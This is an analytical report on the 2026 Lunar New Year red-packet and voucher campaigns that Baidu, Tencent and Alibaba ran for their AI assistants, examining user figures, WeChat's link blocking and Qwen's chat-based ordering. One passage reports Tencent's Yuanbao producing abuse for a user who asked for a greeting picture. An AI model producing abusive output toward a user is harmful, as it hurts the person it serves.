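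By July 2026, there was some evidence that people cared about what an assistant had stored. New rules on humanlike AI were about to take effect, and Doubao and Qwen were removing a feature that let users create their own characters, tutors and companions. Users protested about losing their chat histories, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). But months of conversation with a companion are much harder to replace than a coffee order, so it's unclear from the protests whether users would be as loyal to a shopping assistant.

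Connected services can give people a reason to use a particular assistant. Qwen can shop on Taobao and Doubao's phone assistant can't, so a regular Taobao customer has a reason to keep Qwen, but can still ask Doubao about everything else. Outside businesses also have little reason to choose only one assistant. KFC was in the first group of companies to test WeChat's AI connections in June 2026 and also joined Qwen's network, according to 符小茵.

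By late 2026 there was good evidence that assistants could complete purchases and that the owners of large apps would guard access to those apps, but little evidence that people would settle on one assistant for everything. Tencent's results suggest that an established app may be a better base for a gateway than a new app. In November Lau said Yuanbao had been less successful than the company expected. On the same day Tencent announced 30 million daily users for Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat that was still in limited testing, as 凤凰网's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026) reported. Those users didn't have to install a new app or link another bank card.

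## What did Baidu give away, and what did it get?

Baidu's assistant, Ernie, runs inside the Baidu app, so people who already used the app for search could join the giveaway without downloading anything. Tencent later built the same kind of assistant into WeChat. Baidu offered 500 million yuan (about $72 million) from 26 January to 12 March, and its campaign was the first to open and the last to close. It offered an average of about 11 million yuan a day over the 46 days, compared with roughly 59 million a day for Tencent, which offered 1 billion yuan over 17 days.

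### How a user earned money

Baidu gave out red packets in both the Baidu app and a separate Ernie app. 杨 (2026) reported in *2026年春节红包大战打响* that users could follow a story called "Fantasy Life" and collect red packets for trying its nearly 200 AI effects. According to Pekingnology, Baidu also rewarded people for searching with a photo and making a video with AI.

The largest prizes came from collecting cards. Over four rounds, users tried to complete a set that included rare cards such as 马上发财, a Year of the Horse pun that means both "get rich right away" and "get rich on horseback". The first 1,000 people to finish won 10,000 yuan each, the most one person could receive, according to Caixin. These prizes took 2% of the budget if there were 1,000 winners in all, or 8% if there were 1,000 in every round. Most players could expect very little. If a tenth of the Baidu app's monthly users had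 taken part, the rest of the money would have averaged about 7 yuan each.

Analysts at Citi, whom 杨 cites, argued that the red packets mattered because they made people learn how to use an assistant, and that 7 to 10 days of frequent use might be enough to make people depend on it. By that reasoning, Baidu's long campaign had an advantage over its rivals' shorter ones. But Baidu was mostly paying people to play with pictures and videos, which doesn't teach them to use an assistant for practical tasks such as booking a hotel. Its assistant could do more practical things by then. Rong Luo, who runs Baidu's mobile products, said the company had added nearly 100 services in the last quarter of 2025, especially in health care, travel, education and shopping, according to Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the February 2026 results call.

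Baidu also became the chief AI partner of Beijing Satellite TV's Spring Festival gala, a smaller event than the CCTV Gala it had sponsored in 2019.

### What "quadrupled" meant

On 10 February, the sixteenth day of the campaign, Baidu announced that the assistant's monthly users had grown fourfold, an increase that Caixin dates from the start of the campaign. Baidu also reported a 50-fold increase in image generation, a 40-fold increase in video generation and a nearly fourfold increase in AI phone calls, a feature that could ring older relatives with New Year greetings.

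Baidu's fourfold growth in monthly users compares the campaign period with early 2025, not with the week before the giveaway. The Chinese report by 古 (2026), *百度卡位AI入口 文心助手率先跑出四倍增速*, gives the growth as year on year (同比). The assistant's users couldn't have quadrupled from their December level, because Baidu (2026) reported 202 million monthly users for the assistant in December 2025 and 679 million for the whole Baidu app, which contains it. Four times 202 million is 808 million, well above the total for the app.

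Much of the growth therefore came before the campaign. Suppose the red packets brought in no new users, and the assistant had 202 million monthly users in February, as it did in December. The fourfold claim would still be true if it had about 50 million a year earlier. (The Chinese phrase can also mean growth *by* four times, to five times the old level, in which case the earlier figure would be about 40 million.) A 30-day count ending on 10 February would also include the two weeks from 12 January, before Baidu gave away any money.

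The figures for images and videos are also year on year, and they measure some of the activities that Baidu was rewarding. 古 interprets the increases as a sign that people were moving from holiday experiments to frequent, practical use, but it was too early to know that because the promotion still had a month to run. Video generation was also not new to Baidu's users. Chief executive Robin Li had told investors in November that people were already making millions of AI videos a day on the company's services, according to Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

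Baidu's executives said little about the campaign afterwards. When asked about the New Year competition on the February call, Luo said some competitors had used "very aggressive market strategies" to gain users, and didn't mention Baidu's own giveaway. He repeated December's figure of more than 200 million monthly users for the assistant.

### Two assistants called Ernie

Private estimates from the same weeks make the campaign look like a failure. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's analysis of data from the tracker QuestMobile. The stand-alone Ernie app peaked at 3.4 million weekly users between 9 and 15 February and at 826,000 daily users, which were 55% and 32% above its averages for the year so far. A week later, weekly users had fallen by 27% and daily users by 18%, although the holiday was under way and the giveaway had weeks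 left. Use of the main Baidu app had fallen week after week since the start of the year. Morgan Stanley concluded that Baidu was almost absent from the contest.

Baidu's claims and these estimates can both be accurate because they cover different products, which Luo described on the November call. Ernie Assistant is a feature of the Baidu app. Many people reach it from a search, so it can use what they have just searched for when it answers. Ernie Bot is a separate app where Baidu tries out new ideas, such as turning photos into comic-style pictures. Luo said Baidu wanted Ernie Bot to compete with the leading chatbots eventually, but that the near-term aim was better retention. In February he still called the app a place for "innovation and experimentation".

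The two products differ enormously in size, as Baidu's own counts and QuestMobile's estimates show.

| What is counted | Users | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Baidu app, monthly | 679 million | December 2025 | Baidu |
| Assistant inside the Baidu app, monthly | 202 million | December 2025 | Baidu |
| Assistant inside the Baidu app, daily | over 12 million | November 2025 | Statementdog |
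| Stand-alone Ernie app, weekly peak | 3.4 million | 9 to 15 February 2026 | Wallstreetcn |
| Stand-alone Ernie app, daily peak | 826,000 | February 2026 | Wallstreetcn |

Morgan Stanley's verdict is therefore fair for the stand-alone app but leaves out most of the people who used Ernie. Its figures for the main app don't show how many people used Ernie there, because they count everyone who opened Baidu.

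The assistant can gain users even while the app around it loses them. In December, about 30% of the Baidu app's monthly users also used the assistant, according to KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth*. By March 2026, the app had lost 24 million monthly users, leaving it with 655 million, according to Baidu (2026). QuestMobile's estimates also show a decline. If the assistant's share had risen to a hypothetical 35% by then, it would have had about 229 million users, 27 million more than in December.

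Some of that fall may be seasonal. The app also lost 29 million monthly users between September and December 2025, yet its December total was level with the year before. Still, there is no sign that the giveaway brought Baidu many new users who stayed.

### What a built-in user is worth

Downloading a chatbot shows a small intention to try it, but pressing a button in an app that is already open shows much less, since the person may only want to see what the button does. Baidu can also raise the number of presses by making the button larger or moving it next to the search box.

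Ernie's daily and monthly counts suggest that many people used it only occasionally. With 12 million users on an average day and 202 million over a month, the average monthly user would have opened the assistant on about two days. The ratio of daily to monthly users is 0.06, below the 0.1 to 0.3 that the brokerage Sinolink considered usual for Chinese mobile apps. The true ratio for December was probably higher, because the daily figure is slightly older than the monthly one and was growing quickly. But Ernie would have needed 20 million daily users to reach the bottom of that range.

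Excluding built-in assistants would leave out a lot of real AI use. A person who searches for a New Year's Eve recipe and lets Ernie write out the steps has used a chatbot just as much as someone who asks Doubao. It is harder to decide where to stop counting. Luo said that nearly 70% of Baidu's mobile search result pages contained AI-generated material in October 2025. If reading one of those pages counted as using an AI assistant, Baidu could count most of its search users and would have the largest assistant in China by far.

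In May, Baidu gave investors some evidence of whether people were coming back to the assistant. Li said on the earnings call that it had nearly twice as many daily users in March as a year earlier, and more than three times as many exchanges with them. He also said a larger share of users returned the next day, but gave no figure for the increase (*Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

These numbers are more modest than February's. If monthly users quadrupled over a year while daily users only doubled, the average monthly user opened the assistant on about half as many days as before. But the two comparisons are for different months, so many of February's users may instead have left by March. Either way, the growth in February's monthly users came largely from people who used Ernie rarely or briefly. Exchanges grew faster than daily users, so the people who used it on a given day were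 using it more than before.

Even the March gains can't all be credited to the red packets. The number of exchanges had grown about fivefold in the year to autumn 2025, before the campaign. Baidu also updated its Ernie model in January and, during the holiday, added OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to its app. Either change could have brought people to Baidu's AI features even without the red packets.

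### The cost to Baidu

The giveaway barely shows in Baidu's accounts. Selling, general and administrative costs were 4.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 17% less than a year earlier and 34% less than in the previous quarter. If Baidu paid out the full 500 million yuan and recorded it under this heading, the campaign made up about a tenth of the total. Baidu reported an operating profit of 3.2 billion yuan for the quarter, whereas it made a loss in the quarter of its 2019 Gala campaign.

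The campaign also did not fix the weak advertising business that gave Baidu a reason to promote Ernie. Baidu's revenue from online marketing, which depends heavily on search, fell 22% from a year earlier to 12.6 billion yuan. That business was still weak in the third quarter, according to Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) investor relations material* (2026). Advertising revenue is a poor test of the assistant, though, because a successful assistant could reduce it at first by answering questions that used to lead people to ads. Luo had warned in November that moving search to AI would put near-term pressure on revenue and profit margins.

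Goldman Sachs was more hopeful during the campaign. According to 古, the bank called Baidu the most undervalued route into AI services and thought its AI business could be worth at least 30% more if people began using search to book hotels and buy tickets. People had only just begun completing purchases through Baidu. At its peak during the Double 11 shopping festival in November 2025, the shopping tool in Baidu's AI search handled nearly 6 million yuan in sales.

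### Why Baidu was missing from the final ranking

When Pan and Goh reported Doubao's victory on 25 February, they didn't mention Baidu. Their ranking came from AICPB, whose survey covered the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao and Qwen. It is unclear why AICPB chose those three, but the stand-alone Ernie app was much smaller than any of them. Its peak of 826,000 daily users, by QuestMobile's estimate, was less than 3% of the 30 million that AICPB reported for Qwen, which ranked last of the three.

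Baidu was also missing from other rankings. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) cites a finding by the data company MoonFox that Yuanbao, Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek together had more than 70% of China's chatbot market. According to Caixin, the four most downloaded free iPhone apps in China on 17 February were Yuanbao, Doubao, Qwen and Afu, a medical assistant from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. A download chart can't measure how well Baidu's assistant did, because nobody needs to download it.

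Including Baidu's built-in assistant would have affected the comparison with Qwen more at the start of the contest than at the end. AICPB estimated that Qwen had fewer than 10 million daily users in early February, while Baidu had claimed over 12 million for its assistant in November. Baidu may have started ahead, but its assistant would have needed about two and a half times its November daily users to match Qwen's New Year's Eve peak.

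## How did Tencent's one-billion-yuan giveaway work, and why did WeChat block it?

On 26 January 2026, Pony Ma told Tencent's staff that he hoped to repeat WeChat's red-packet success with Yuanbao and that AI was the company's only significant investment, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes!* (2026). On the same day, Tencent began testing Yuanbao Pai, a group-chat feature inside the app. Li (2026) notes in *Tencent tests AI social networking* that WeChat's red packets had first appeared exactly 12 years earlier.

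Baidu ran its promotion in an app that hundreds of millions of people already used, but Tencent needed people to install a new one, Yuanbao. QuestMobile estimated that Yuanbao had 20.84 million weekly users in mid-December, less than a seventh of Doubao's 155 million.

### Prize draws and shared links

The giveaway opened at midnight on 1 February to anyone with the latest version of Yuanbao. Its main attraction was a draw for cash prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. A user found the first "Little Horse Card", worth the full 10,000, after 44 seconds, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*. People could also unlock "blessing" red packets by giving the assistant the right phrase or answer, such as a word containing "horse", a line of poetry or the solution to a physics problem.

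People could earn extra draws by completing AI tasks, such as making a New Year picture, or by sharing links. Users got one more draw for each friend who claimed a red packet through their link, up to 30 (刺猬公社, 2026, *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？*).

An extra draw was worth at most about 0.28 yuan on average, since Tencent counted more than 3.6 billion draws and the whole giveaway was 1 billion yuan. Someone who got 30 friends to claim could expect no more than about 8 yuan. But posting a link was free, and any draw might win 10,000 yuan.

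Tencent scheduled the campaign for 1 to 17 February, according to Deep News' *Tencent Wrongly Accused! Users Mistake Yuanbao for Insurance Platform, Demand Refunds*. Some accounts say it ended on 23 February, but the earlier date is better supported because the campaign's final totals cover 16 days and stop at midnight on the 17th. The 23rd was the last day of the public holiday, and that date may come from a follow-up promotion. Tencent had another offer planned for 21 February, the fifth day of the New Year, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Yuanbao App Achieves 50 Million Daily and 114 Million Monthly Active Users*.

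### Yuanbao Pai

Yuanbao Pai, which some English articles call Yuanbao Party, was supposed to give people something to do in the app besides collecting money. Users can create or join a group and ask the assistant to summarize the conversation, turn a photo into a meme or remind members of their fitness and reading goals. They can invite friends from WeChat and QQ, Tencent's older messaging service. Tencent also planned to let groups watch films and listen to music together.

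Li reported that Tencent would probably open the feature to everyone after the holiday, but it opened sooner. Tencent handed out red packets in Pai during the campaign and showed the NBA All-Star events there from 14 to 16 February, according to the technology site DoNews.

In criticism published on 2 February, Ma Jinnan said Pai would struggle because people already had more group chats than they wanted. Subsidies can persuade someone to change food delivery apps because they can switch alone, but a family chat moves only if the whole family agrees, and Ma saw no good reason for a family to leave WeChat. Newcomers who came for the money also found a feature that looked like a WeChat group, with no explanation of what it was for.

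Tencent gave out more than 11 million surprise red packets in Pai. That figure shows that people went there to collect money, but not whether they stayed to talk. In March, Tencent released a desktop version of Pai and let users add bots built with OpenClaw, DoNews reported.

### How WeChat blocked the links

Yuanbao's links spread widely across WeChat on the first day. Ma describes messages in work, family and alumni groups saying that a friend had sent a cash red packet. Some groups expelled members who kept posting them. Other people set up mutual-aid groups, where members could post unlimited links and click on each other's.

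On 2 February, the surge of visitors briefly made parts of Yuanbao unstable. *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* (Huang, 2026) says that the news outlet The Paper reported that day on an internal Tencent letter defending the campaign. According to the letter, the campaign differed from the "induced sharing" that WeChat prohibits because anyone could collect a basic red packet without completing a task or recruiting a friend. The letter added that the same principle would apply to other companies' promotions. 刺猬公社 treats this report as unconfirmed.

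WeChat blocked Yuanbao's links on 4 February, the first day people could withdraw their winnings. At 10:26 a.m. it announced that users had complained about Yuanbao, and that the campaign used tasks and red packets to make people post links to groups repeatedly. People then had to copy the links into a browser to open them. Within about 20 minutes, Yuanbao replied on the social app Xiaohongshu that it was urgently changing how sharing worked.

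Yuanbao then switched from links to text passcodes, which users copy from a chat and enter in the app. WeChat blocked red-packet links from Baidu's Ernie assistant on the same day, also for induced sharing, according to DoNews.

Two days later Alibaba started handing out vouchers through Qwen, and WeChat blocked Qwen's link too. Users also found on 6 February that they could no longer copy the codes for Qwen or Yuanbao in WeChat, which ended Yuanbao's workaround after about two days.

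### Why WeChat did it

WeChat's rules for external links prohibit "inducing sharing via benefits", as translated in *WeChat responds to blocking Yuanbao* (2026), an unsigned post on Juejin, a site for software developers. WeChat tightened these rules in October 2019 by banning links that require users to get clicks from their contacts (TechNode, 2019). The 2019 policy also banned rewards for downloading apps, according to Graziani's *An in-depth look at WeChat's new rules on incentivized sharing* (2019).

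If those rules still applied in 2026, the internal letter's defence was weak. Even if the basic red packet had no conditions, people earned extra draws by getting friends to click, and they had to install or update the app to collect their money.

Spam is the simplest explanation for the block. The complaints match other accounts, and WeChat had good reason to worry that people would leave or mute their groups. It had less reason to care about Yuanbao's growth, since the two products belong to separate business groups within Tencent. Still, WeChat waited three days while the links spread. If the letter is genuine, an internal argument over whether the campaign broke the rules may have caused the delay.

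WeChat also wanted to be seen treating everyone alike. Its public relations director wrote that morning, "User experience comes first, we treat everyone equally." Huang argues that an exception for Yuanbao would have destroyed WeChat's credibility in policing other companies' links. Equal treatment explains why WeChat included Yuanbao in the ban, but WeChat could also have treated the companies equally by allowing all their links, as the letter suggested. Alibaba could then have used WeChat to spread a campaign with three times Yuanbao's budget.

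The ban probably hurt Alibaba and Baidu more than it hurt Tencent. 蓝鲸新闻's *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026) notes that many people downloaded Yuanbao after repeatedly seeing Tencent's promotions for it inside WeChat. Tencent could keep advertising it there even when users couldn't share the links.

The Juejin post argues that WeChat also had a legal motive, because blocking ByteDance's promotions for induced sharing while allowing Yuanbao's would have risked an antitrust investigation. This is plausible, but the post offers no evidence that a regulator had raised the matter, and WeChat's own statement was about spam and user experience. Legal risk could help explain why WeChat blocked Yuanbao as well as its rivals, but it isn't needed to explain why WeChat blocked the rivals. WeChat had already blocked Baidu's red-packet links in 2019, when Tencent had no campaign of its own that could draw charges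 of favouritism.

Huang called the block a heavy blow to the campaign, but people kept downloading Yuanbao. The app had spent some time between fifth and tenth place on Apple's chart of free apps in China before leading it from 1 to 4 February, and it was still in the top four on 17 February.

### What Tencent reported

Tencent published totals for the campaign on 17 February. The daily averages in this table divide them by the 16 days they cover.

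| What Tencent counted | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draws | over 3.6 billion | 225 million |
| AI creations | over 1 billion | 63 million |
| Claims of red packets shared by others | over 210 million | 13 million |
| Blessing red packets unlocked | over 64 million | 4 million |
| Surprise red packets in Yuanbao Pai | over 11 million | 0.7 million |

Sharing produced only a small part of this activity. Even if every claim of a shared red packet earned the sharer another draw, those extra draws would make up about 6% of the total. Sharing was useful to Tencent mainly for reaching people. More than 34 million people received red packets shared by others, and they claimed about six each on average.

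On 18 February Tencent announced that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users and reached 114 million monthly users, according to KrASIA's *Yuanbao exceeds 50 million DAUs*. The monthly figure was about three and a half times the 33 million Caixin reported for September. AICPB also put the daily peak at 50 million, though trackers disagree about the holiday figures.

Yuanbao's daily users were about 44% of its monthly users, well above the 10% to 30% that Sinolink considered usual for Chinese apps. The promotion gave people a reason to open the app every day, so the high ratio is weaker evidence of loyalty than it would be in an ordinary month. Tencent reported that users claimed red packets fastest at midnight, after staying up for the next day's supply.

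Tencent also said that 49% of active participants lived in third- and fourth-tier cities or smaller places (Chinese marketers rank cities in tiers by size and wealth). In Yuanbao Pai the share was 47%. Well over half of China's population lives in these smaller places, so their residents were underrepresented. The 49% comes without a figure for the months before, so it is unclear how much the campaign changed the mix of Yuanbao's users.

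### Did people learn to use the assistant?

Many critics doubted that people who came for cash would learn to use Yuanbao for anything else. In *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway Can’t Buy an AI*, Sun (2026) argued that the comparison with 2015 was wrong, because cash can persuade people to link a bank card but doesn't improve an assistant's answers. Sun expected people to make a few memes with Yuanbao and then take their serious work to a better model.

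Sun names DeepSeek as one of the assistants that Yuanbao trailed, which is a little odd because Yuanbao had offered DeepSeek's models since 2025. But Yuanbao's history supports the broader argument, because a better product had already brought it rapid growth without a national cash giveaway. Caixin reported that Yuanbao's daily users increased tenfold after Tencent added those models.

On New Year's Eve, a user in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year greeting picture, and after several rounds of changes it produced abuse. Tencent apologized and said it had fixed a malfunction in the model, DoNews reported. This was one case among a billion creations, but it showed how newcomers could get a bad first impression on the night when families were most likely to be trying the app together.

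Tencent had evidence that people were doing more than clicking on links. On 6 February it said use of Yuanbao's image generator had risen 30-fold since the campaign page opened, and the average user was spending over 80% more time in the app each day. New users were having more than eight question-and-answer rounds a day, according to Deep News' *Tencent Unveils New Spring Festival Red Envelope Feature in Yuanbao App*.

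The first two figures are weak evidence of learning. Tencent rewarded users for making pictures, among other tasks, and time in the app presumably includes time spent on prize draws. The most popular template across all age groups was "Money Full Bag", which suggests that many of the billion creations were festive pictures people made in a few taps.

The eight rounds of conversation are a better answer to the critics, because someone who has asked a chatbot eight questions has at least learned how to talk to one. Some of those exchanges may have been attempts to guess a blessing phrase, but even guessing involves talking to the assistant, which sharing a link doesn't.

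Tencent also moved its rewards further in that direction. Two days after WeChat blocked the links, Tencent announced a new activity that would pay people for interacting with an animated Yuanbao character. In December, TMTPost's *从硅谷到春晚* (2026) described the 2026 campaigns as more carefully designed than the phone-shaking promotion of 2015, because Yuanbao users had to chat with the AI for a few rounds before they got their money. That requirement can't have applied to every red packet if the internal letter was right about the basic ones.

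To find out whether the rewards created a lasting habit, TMTPost recommends withholding them from a random 5% or so of eligible users, then checking a month or two later whether the people who were paid use the product more. Tencent's figures from 6 February don't measure lasting use, because they come from the middle of the campaign, when everyone still had a reason to open the app. By September, Yuanbao was down to 37.33 million monthly users, according to 蓝鲸新闻.

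The same TMTPost article cites the economist Pan Helin, who thinks red packets help most with people who have never used AI and do little for those who already use it. Under Tencent's link-sharing rule, a user earned the same extra draw for bringing in someone who had never used a chatbot as for bringing in someone who used Doubao every day.

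## How did Alibaba turn three billion yuan into orders placed through a chatbot?

Alibaba mostly gave out vouchers that people could spend only by asking its assistant, Qwen, to order something, whereas Tencent gave people cash they could withdraw and spend anywhere. On 6 February 2026, Alibaba advertised the first vouchers as free milk tea, though they also worked for meals and groceries. TechNode called the giveaway Alibaba's most expensive Spring Festival campaign ever. The company's founder, Jack Ma, met the Qwen team two days before the launch, according to Yicai Global.

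### What one user could collect

Anyone who logged in to the latest version of the app got one voucher worth 25 yuan (about $3.60), with no minimum purchase. They could earn up to 20 more by inviting new users, one for each person who joined. This adds up to the reported limit of 21 vouchers for this first wave, worth 525 yuan in total according to *千问呼吁:先集满21张免单卡 再慢慢错峰下单* (勃潺, 2026). Users who successfully invited three people in a day also entered a draw for prizes worth up to 10,000 yuan.

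Many people posted online that they had all 21 vouchers, but most users must have had far fewer. Someone with 21 vouchers had brought in 20 new users, each of whom would have needed to bring in 20 more to do the same. If each new user counted for only one inviter, the campaign gave out at most two or three vouchers per new user on average, depending on whether the invited friend's reward was in addition to the login voucher.

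WeChat made recruiting harder by blocking Qwen's links and text codes on the first day. (Yuanbao's codes worked again by the following evening, according to Deep News' *Yuanbao Red Packet Passwords Now Shareable on WeChat*.)

### From a request to a delivery

On 15 January, three weeks before the giveaway, Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen could order food and drinks through Taobao Instant Commerce, the delivery service formerly called Ele.me, and take payment through Alipay in the same chat.

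A new user first links a Taobao account, then types or says something like "I want to order a milk tea". Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) explains that Qwen lists drinks from nearby shops, and the user picks one and says how they like it. In *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that when they tried the feature, Qwen suggested an Americano from the chain Luckin Coffee, and a button marked "Choose it" took them to Alipay to pay. Taobao Instant Commerce passes the order to the shop, and a delivery rider collects the drink.

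In the conversation, the AI model has to work out what the person wants, find options that fit and turn the answer into an order with a shop, a drink and an address. It also compares prices and applies the best available promotion, according to The Paypers' *Alipay rolls out the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in China* (2026). The shops, menus, prices, payment accounts and riders all come from businesses that Alibaba and its affiliate already ran. Qwen replaced a delivery app's search pages and menus, but the rest of the order worked much as before.

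The user still had to approve the purchase. The protocol in The Paypers' title is a set of technical rules that lets AI agents and shops work together without a separate connection for each pair. It allows instant payment, where the user confirms each purchase, and delegated authorisation, where the user sets conditions in advance, such as a spending limit and preferred shops, and the AI then buys without asking again. Alibaba says Qwen requires "explicit user confirmation", so February's orders almost certainly used instant payment.

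Buying something took two or three conversational turns, less than half as many as ordering through an ordinary app, according to the Hangzhou government's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026). That comparison is hard to interpret, because ordering through an ordinary delivery app doesn't involve conversation. Someone who always orders the same drink can probably reorder it there in a few taps.

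A chatbot is more useful when the request is complicated. At the January launch, Alibaba vice president Wu Jia asked Qwen for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain, and it placed the order, applied the discounts and paid. Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days* describes a user who asks for a ticket to Hanshan Temple for the next day. Qwen replies that Saturday will be busy and suggests going in the morning. The user then chooses a ticket from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, and pays.

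Qwen was less useful for general shopping. In January, people could ask it for advice on some kinds of Taobao goods but had to go to Taobao to buy them. In mid-February, Alibaba was still developing a way to buy them inside Qwen.

### The first four days

Alibaba expected 1 million orders on 6 February and got 15 million, Wu said in an interview reported in Deep News' *Qianwen President Wu Jia*. Staff began at midnight with a trial for a limited group. They had set aside 50,000 vouchers to last until 6 a.m., but users claimed them all in eight minutes.

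Users placed 5 million orders in the campaign's first five hours and 10 million in the first nine, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). The second figure comes from Alibaba, according to Baptista's *Alibaba's overloaded AI chatbot stops issuing coupons, asks shoppers for patience* (2026). Ten million orders in nine hours is about 300 a second. The campaign page stopped loading in several parts of China, and Alibaba told Yicai Global that it was "urgently adding resources".

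The vouchers worked at more than 300,000 drinks shops, including branches of Heytea, Nayuki and Luckin. Fifteen million orders averaged about 50 per shop, but some shops evidently received many more. Photographs of shops packed with delivery riders circulated all weekend, according to Global Times' *AI giants ramp up user competition* (2026). GDN Online (2026) reported that the surge forced some shops to close.

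On Sunday, 8 February, the Qwen team posted on the social network Weibo that the service was overloaded and asked users to give it a break. On Monday, Baptista found that Qwen had temporarily stopped issuing coupons. Reuters asked it several times to buy things, and it refused in slightly different words each time. But Alibaba's totals imply an average of about 21 million orders a day from 7 to 11 February, more than on the first day, so the overload can't have stopped most people for long.

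The problem was partly a shortage of computing capacity and partly a shortage of people to make and deliver tea, which more servers could not fix. On 7 February, the Qwen team advised users to collect all 21 vouchers before ordering and to avoid the rush. It also suggested spending them on fish, vegetables, eggs or cakes from Alibaba's grocery chain Hema, which had more spare delivery capacity.

### More time and more vouchers

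The same morning, Alibaba moved the vouchers' expiry date from 23 to 28 February and promised that people would be able to use them all. It later extended them again, to 3 March, according to Wallstreetcn.

Deep News reports that in a second wave, from 14 to 17 February, Alibaba let each user claim up to ten more 25-yuan vouchers, valid until 30 April. They covered cinema tickets, attractions, hotels and flights as well as food and groceries. A user who collected the maximum in both waves had 31 vouchers worth 775 yuan. If that is right, some people could still order at Alibaba's expense for eight weeks after 3 March, which matters for any measurement of how many users stayed.

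The campaign soon exceeded its budget. Three billion yuan covers 120 million vouchers at their full value of 25 yuan, and users had placed more than 120 million orders by 11 February. If each order used a full voucher, the budget ran out in six days. Many orders may have cost Alibaba less than 25 yuan, but Wu said on 15 February that spending was already well above the announced sum. (Deep News gives that sum as 30 billion, another mistranslation of 3 billion.) Morgan Stanley later estimated the total at more than 5 billion.

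Alibaba (2026) told investors that acquiring users for Qwen was one of three main reasons for its net cash outflow of 17.3 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026, alongside fast delivery and cloud infrastructure. A year earlier, it had a net inflow of 3.7 billion yuan. The company did not give a separate amount for Qwen.

### Where the 200 million orders came from

The total of nearly 200 million orders seems to come from Alibaba, though Pan and Goh's Reuters article credited it to the tracker AICPB. Alibaba (2026) reported it in March as the total for the holiday, and a news report carried by MoonFox attributes it to a statement by Qwen. AICPB probably repeated Alibaba's number, since a firm that tracks app use from outside has no obvious way to count orders inside a chat.

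The earlier figure of more than 120 million orders in six days also comes from Alibaba, which published *Qwen App's CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* (Wang, 2026) on its news site. According to *Alipay AI Payment Exceeds 120 Million Transactions in One Week* (FF News, 2026), Alipay reported more than 120 million transactions in roughly the same week through AI Pay, its service for payments made through AI agents. Alipay belongs to Alibaba's affiliate and would have processed many of the same orders, so its count is not an independent check.

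Combining these totals with Wu's figure for the first day shows how the pace changed.

| Period | Orders | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 15 million | 15 million |
| 7 to 11 February | about 105 million | 21 million |
| 12 to 23 February | about 80 million | 7 million |

Orders fell by two-thirds after 11 February, even though Alibaba issued new vouchers on the 14th. By then many people had presumably used their first voucher and had nobody left to invite. Some shops and riders would also have stopped work for the New Year.

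Users had placed at least 120 million of the orders by 11 February, when Wang says the app was running on the older Qwen3. Alibaba didn't release Qwen3.5-Plus until 16 February, so the dates don't support the Hangzhou government's claim that the new model powered the surge in use. The model may still have helped with the later orders. Alibaba says it runs more efficiently, and its "mixture-of-experts" design uses only part of the network for each request.

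### What people bought, and who they were

Users had ordered about 102 million drinks by 23 February, including 55 million cups of milk tea, 35 million of fruit tea and 11 million of coffee. Even if each cup was a separate order, drinks made up only about half of the 200 million orders. The rest were for things such as groceries, meals and tickets, including more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs, or roughly 50 million eggs at 60 grams each.

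Most users seem to have ordered only once. About 140 million people first tried AI shopping through Qwen by the end of February, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). If each of them placed at least one of the 200 million orders, at most 60 million could have ordered again, so at least 80 million, or 57%, ordered just once. This estimate is rough because the periods differ by a few days, but it implies that the typical user needed only one login voucher.

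KrASIA's *Qwen sees 130 million AI shoppers* gives Alibaba's count of people who had ordered through Qwen as more than 130 million by 17 February, the first day of the Lunar New Year. So only about 10 million more people placed a first order in the rest of the month.

Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas. Alibaba reported about the same share on 11 February, on 17 February and at the end of the holiday. City workers who had gone home to their families would have raised the share, but it was already about as high before the public holiday began on the 15th, which suggests that they weren't the main reason. Alibaba didn't say what share of its ordinary delivery orders comes from these areas, so it's unclear whether Qwen reached them any better than Alibaba's older apps do.

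More than 4 million people aged 60 or over placed orders, according to a Qwen statement repeated in iTiger's *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival*. They made up about 3% of the people who tried AI shopping, a smaller share than the 5% of China's AI users they made up in CNNIC's December survey.

Wang also reports that 1.56 million people over 60 made their first-ever online purchase through Qwen in the first six days. This is better evidence that the chatbot was useful, because people who find shopping apps confusing may find it easier to ask for something aloud. But Alibaba can't see what people buy from rivals such as JD.com, so "first" may mean the first purchase on its own services. Some of these buyers may also have had help. Users needed new accounts to earn vouchers, and Deep News describes people planning to sign up relatives at New Year gatherings. If a grandson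 set up Qwen on his grandmother's phone and placed an order, she would have been included in Alibaba's count.

### AI help or free tea?

Users had to order through Qwen to spend a voucher, so the orders can't show whether they preferred it to the ordinary Taobao app. Alibaba could have tested this by giving some users a voucher that worked in either one and counting how many chose Qwen, but it has published no such comparison.

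The resale market is a sign that many people only wanted the drinks. With a voucher, a milk tea cost one cent. Deep News reported that by 7 February, people on second-hand trading sites were offering to place Qwen orders for others at 6 to 10 yuan each. The buyer sent an address and phone number and got a drink without opening Qwen. Qwen's customer service said the rules banned resale and that the company could freeze or take back vouchers.

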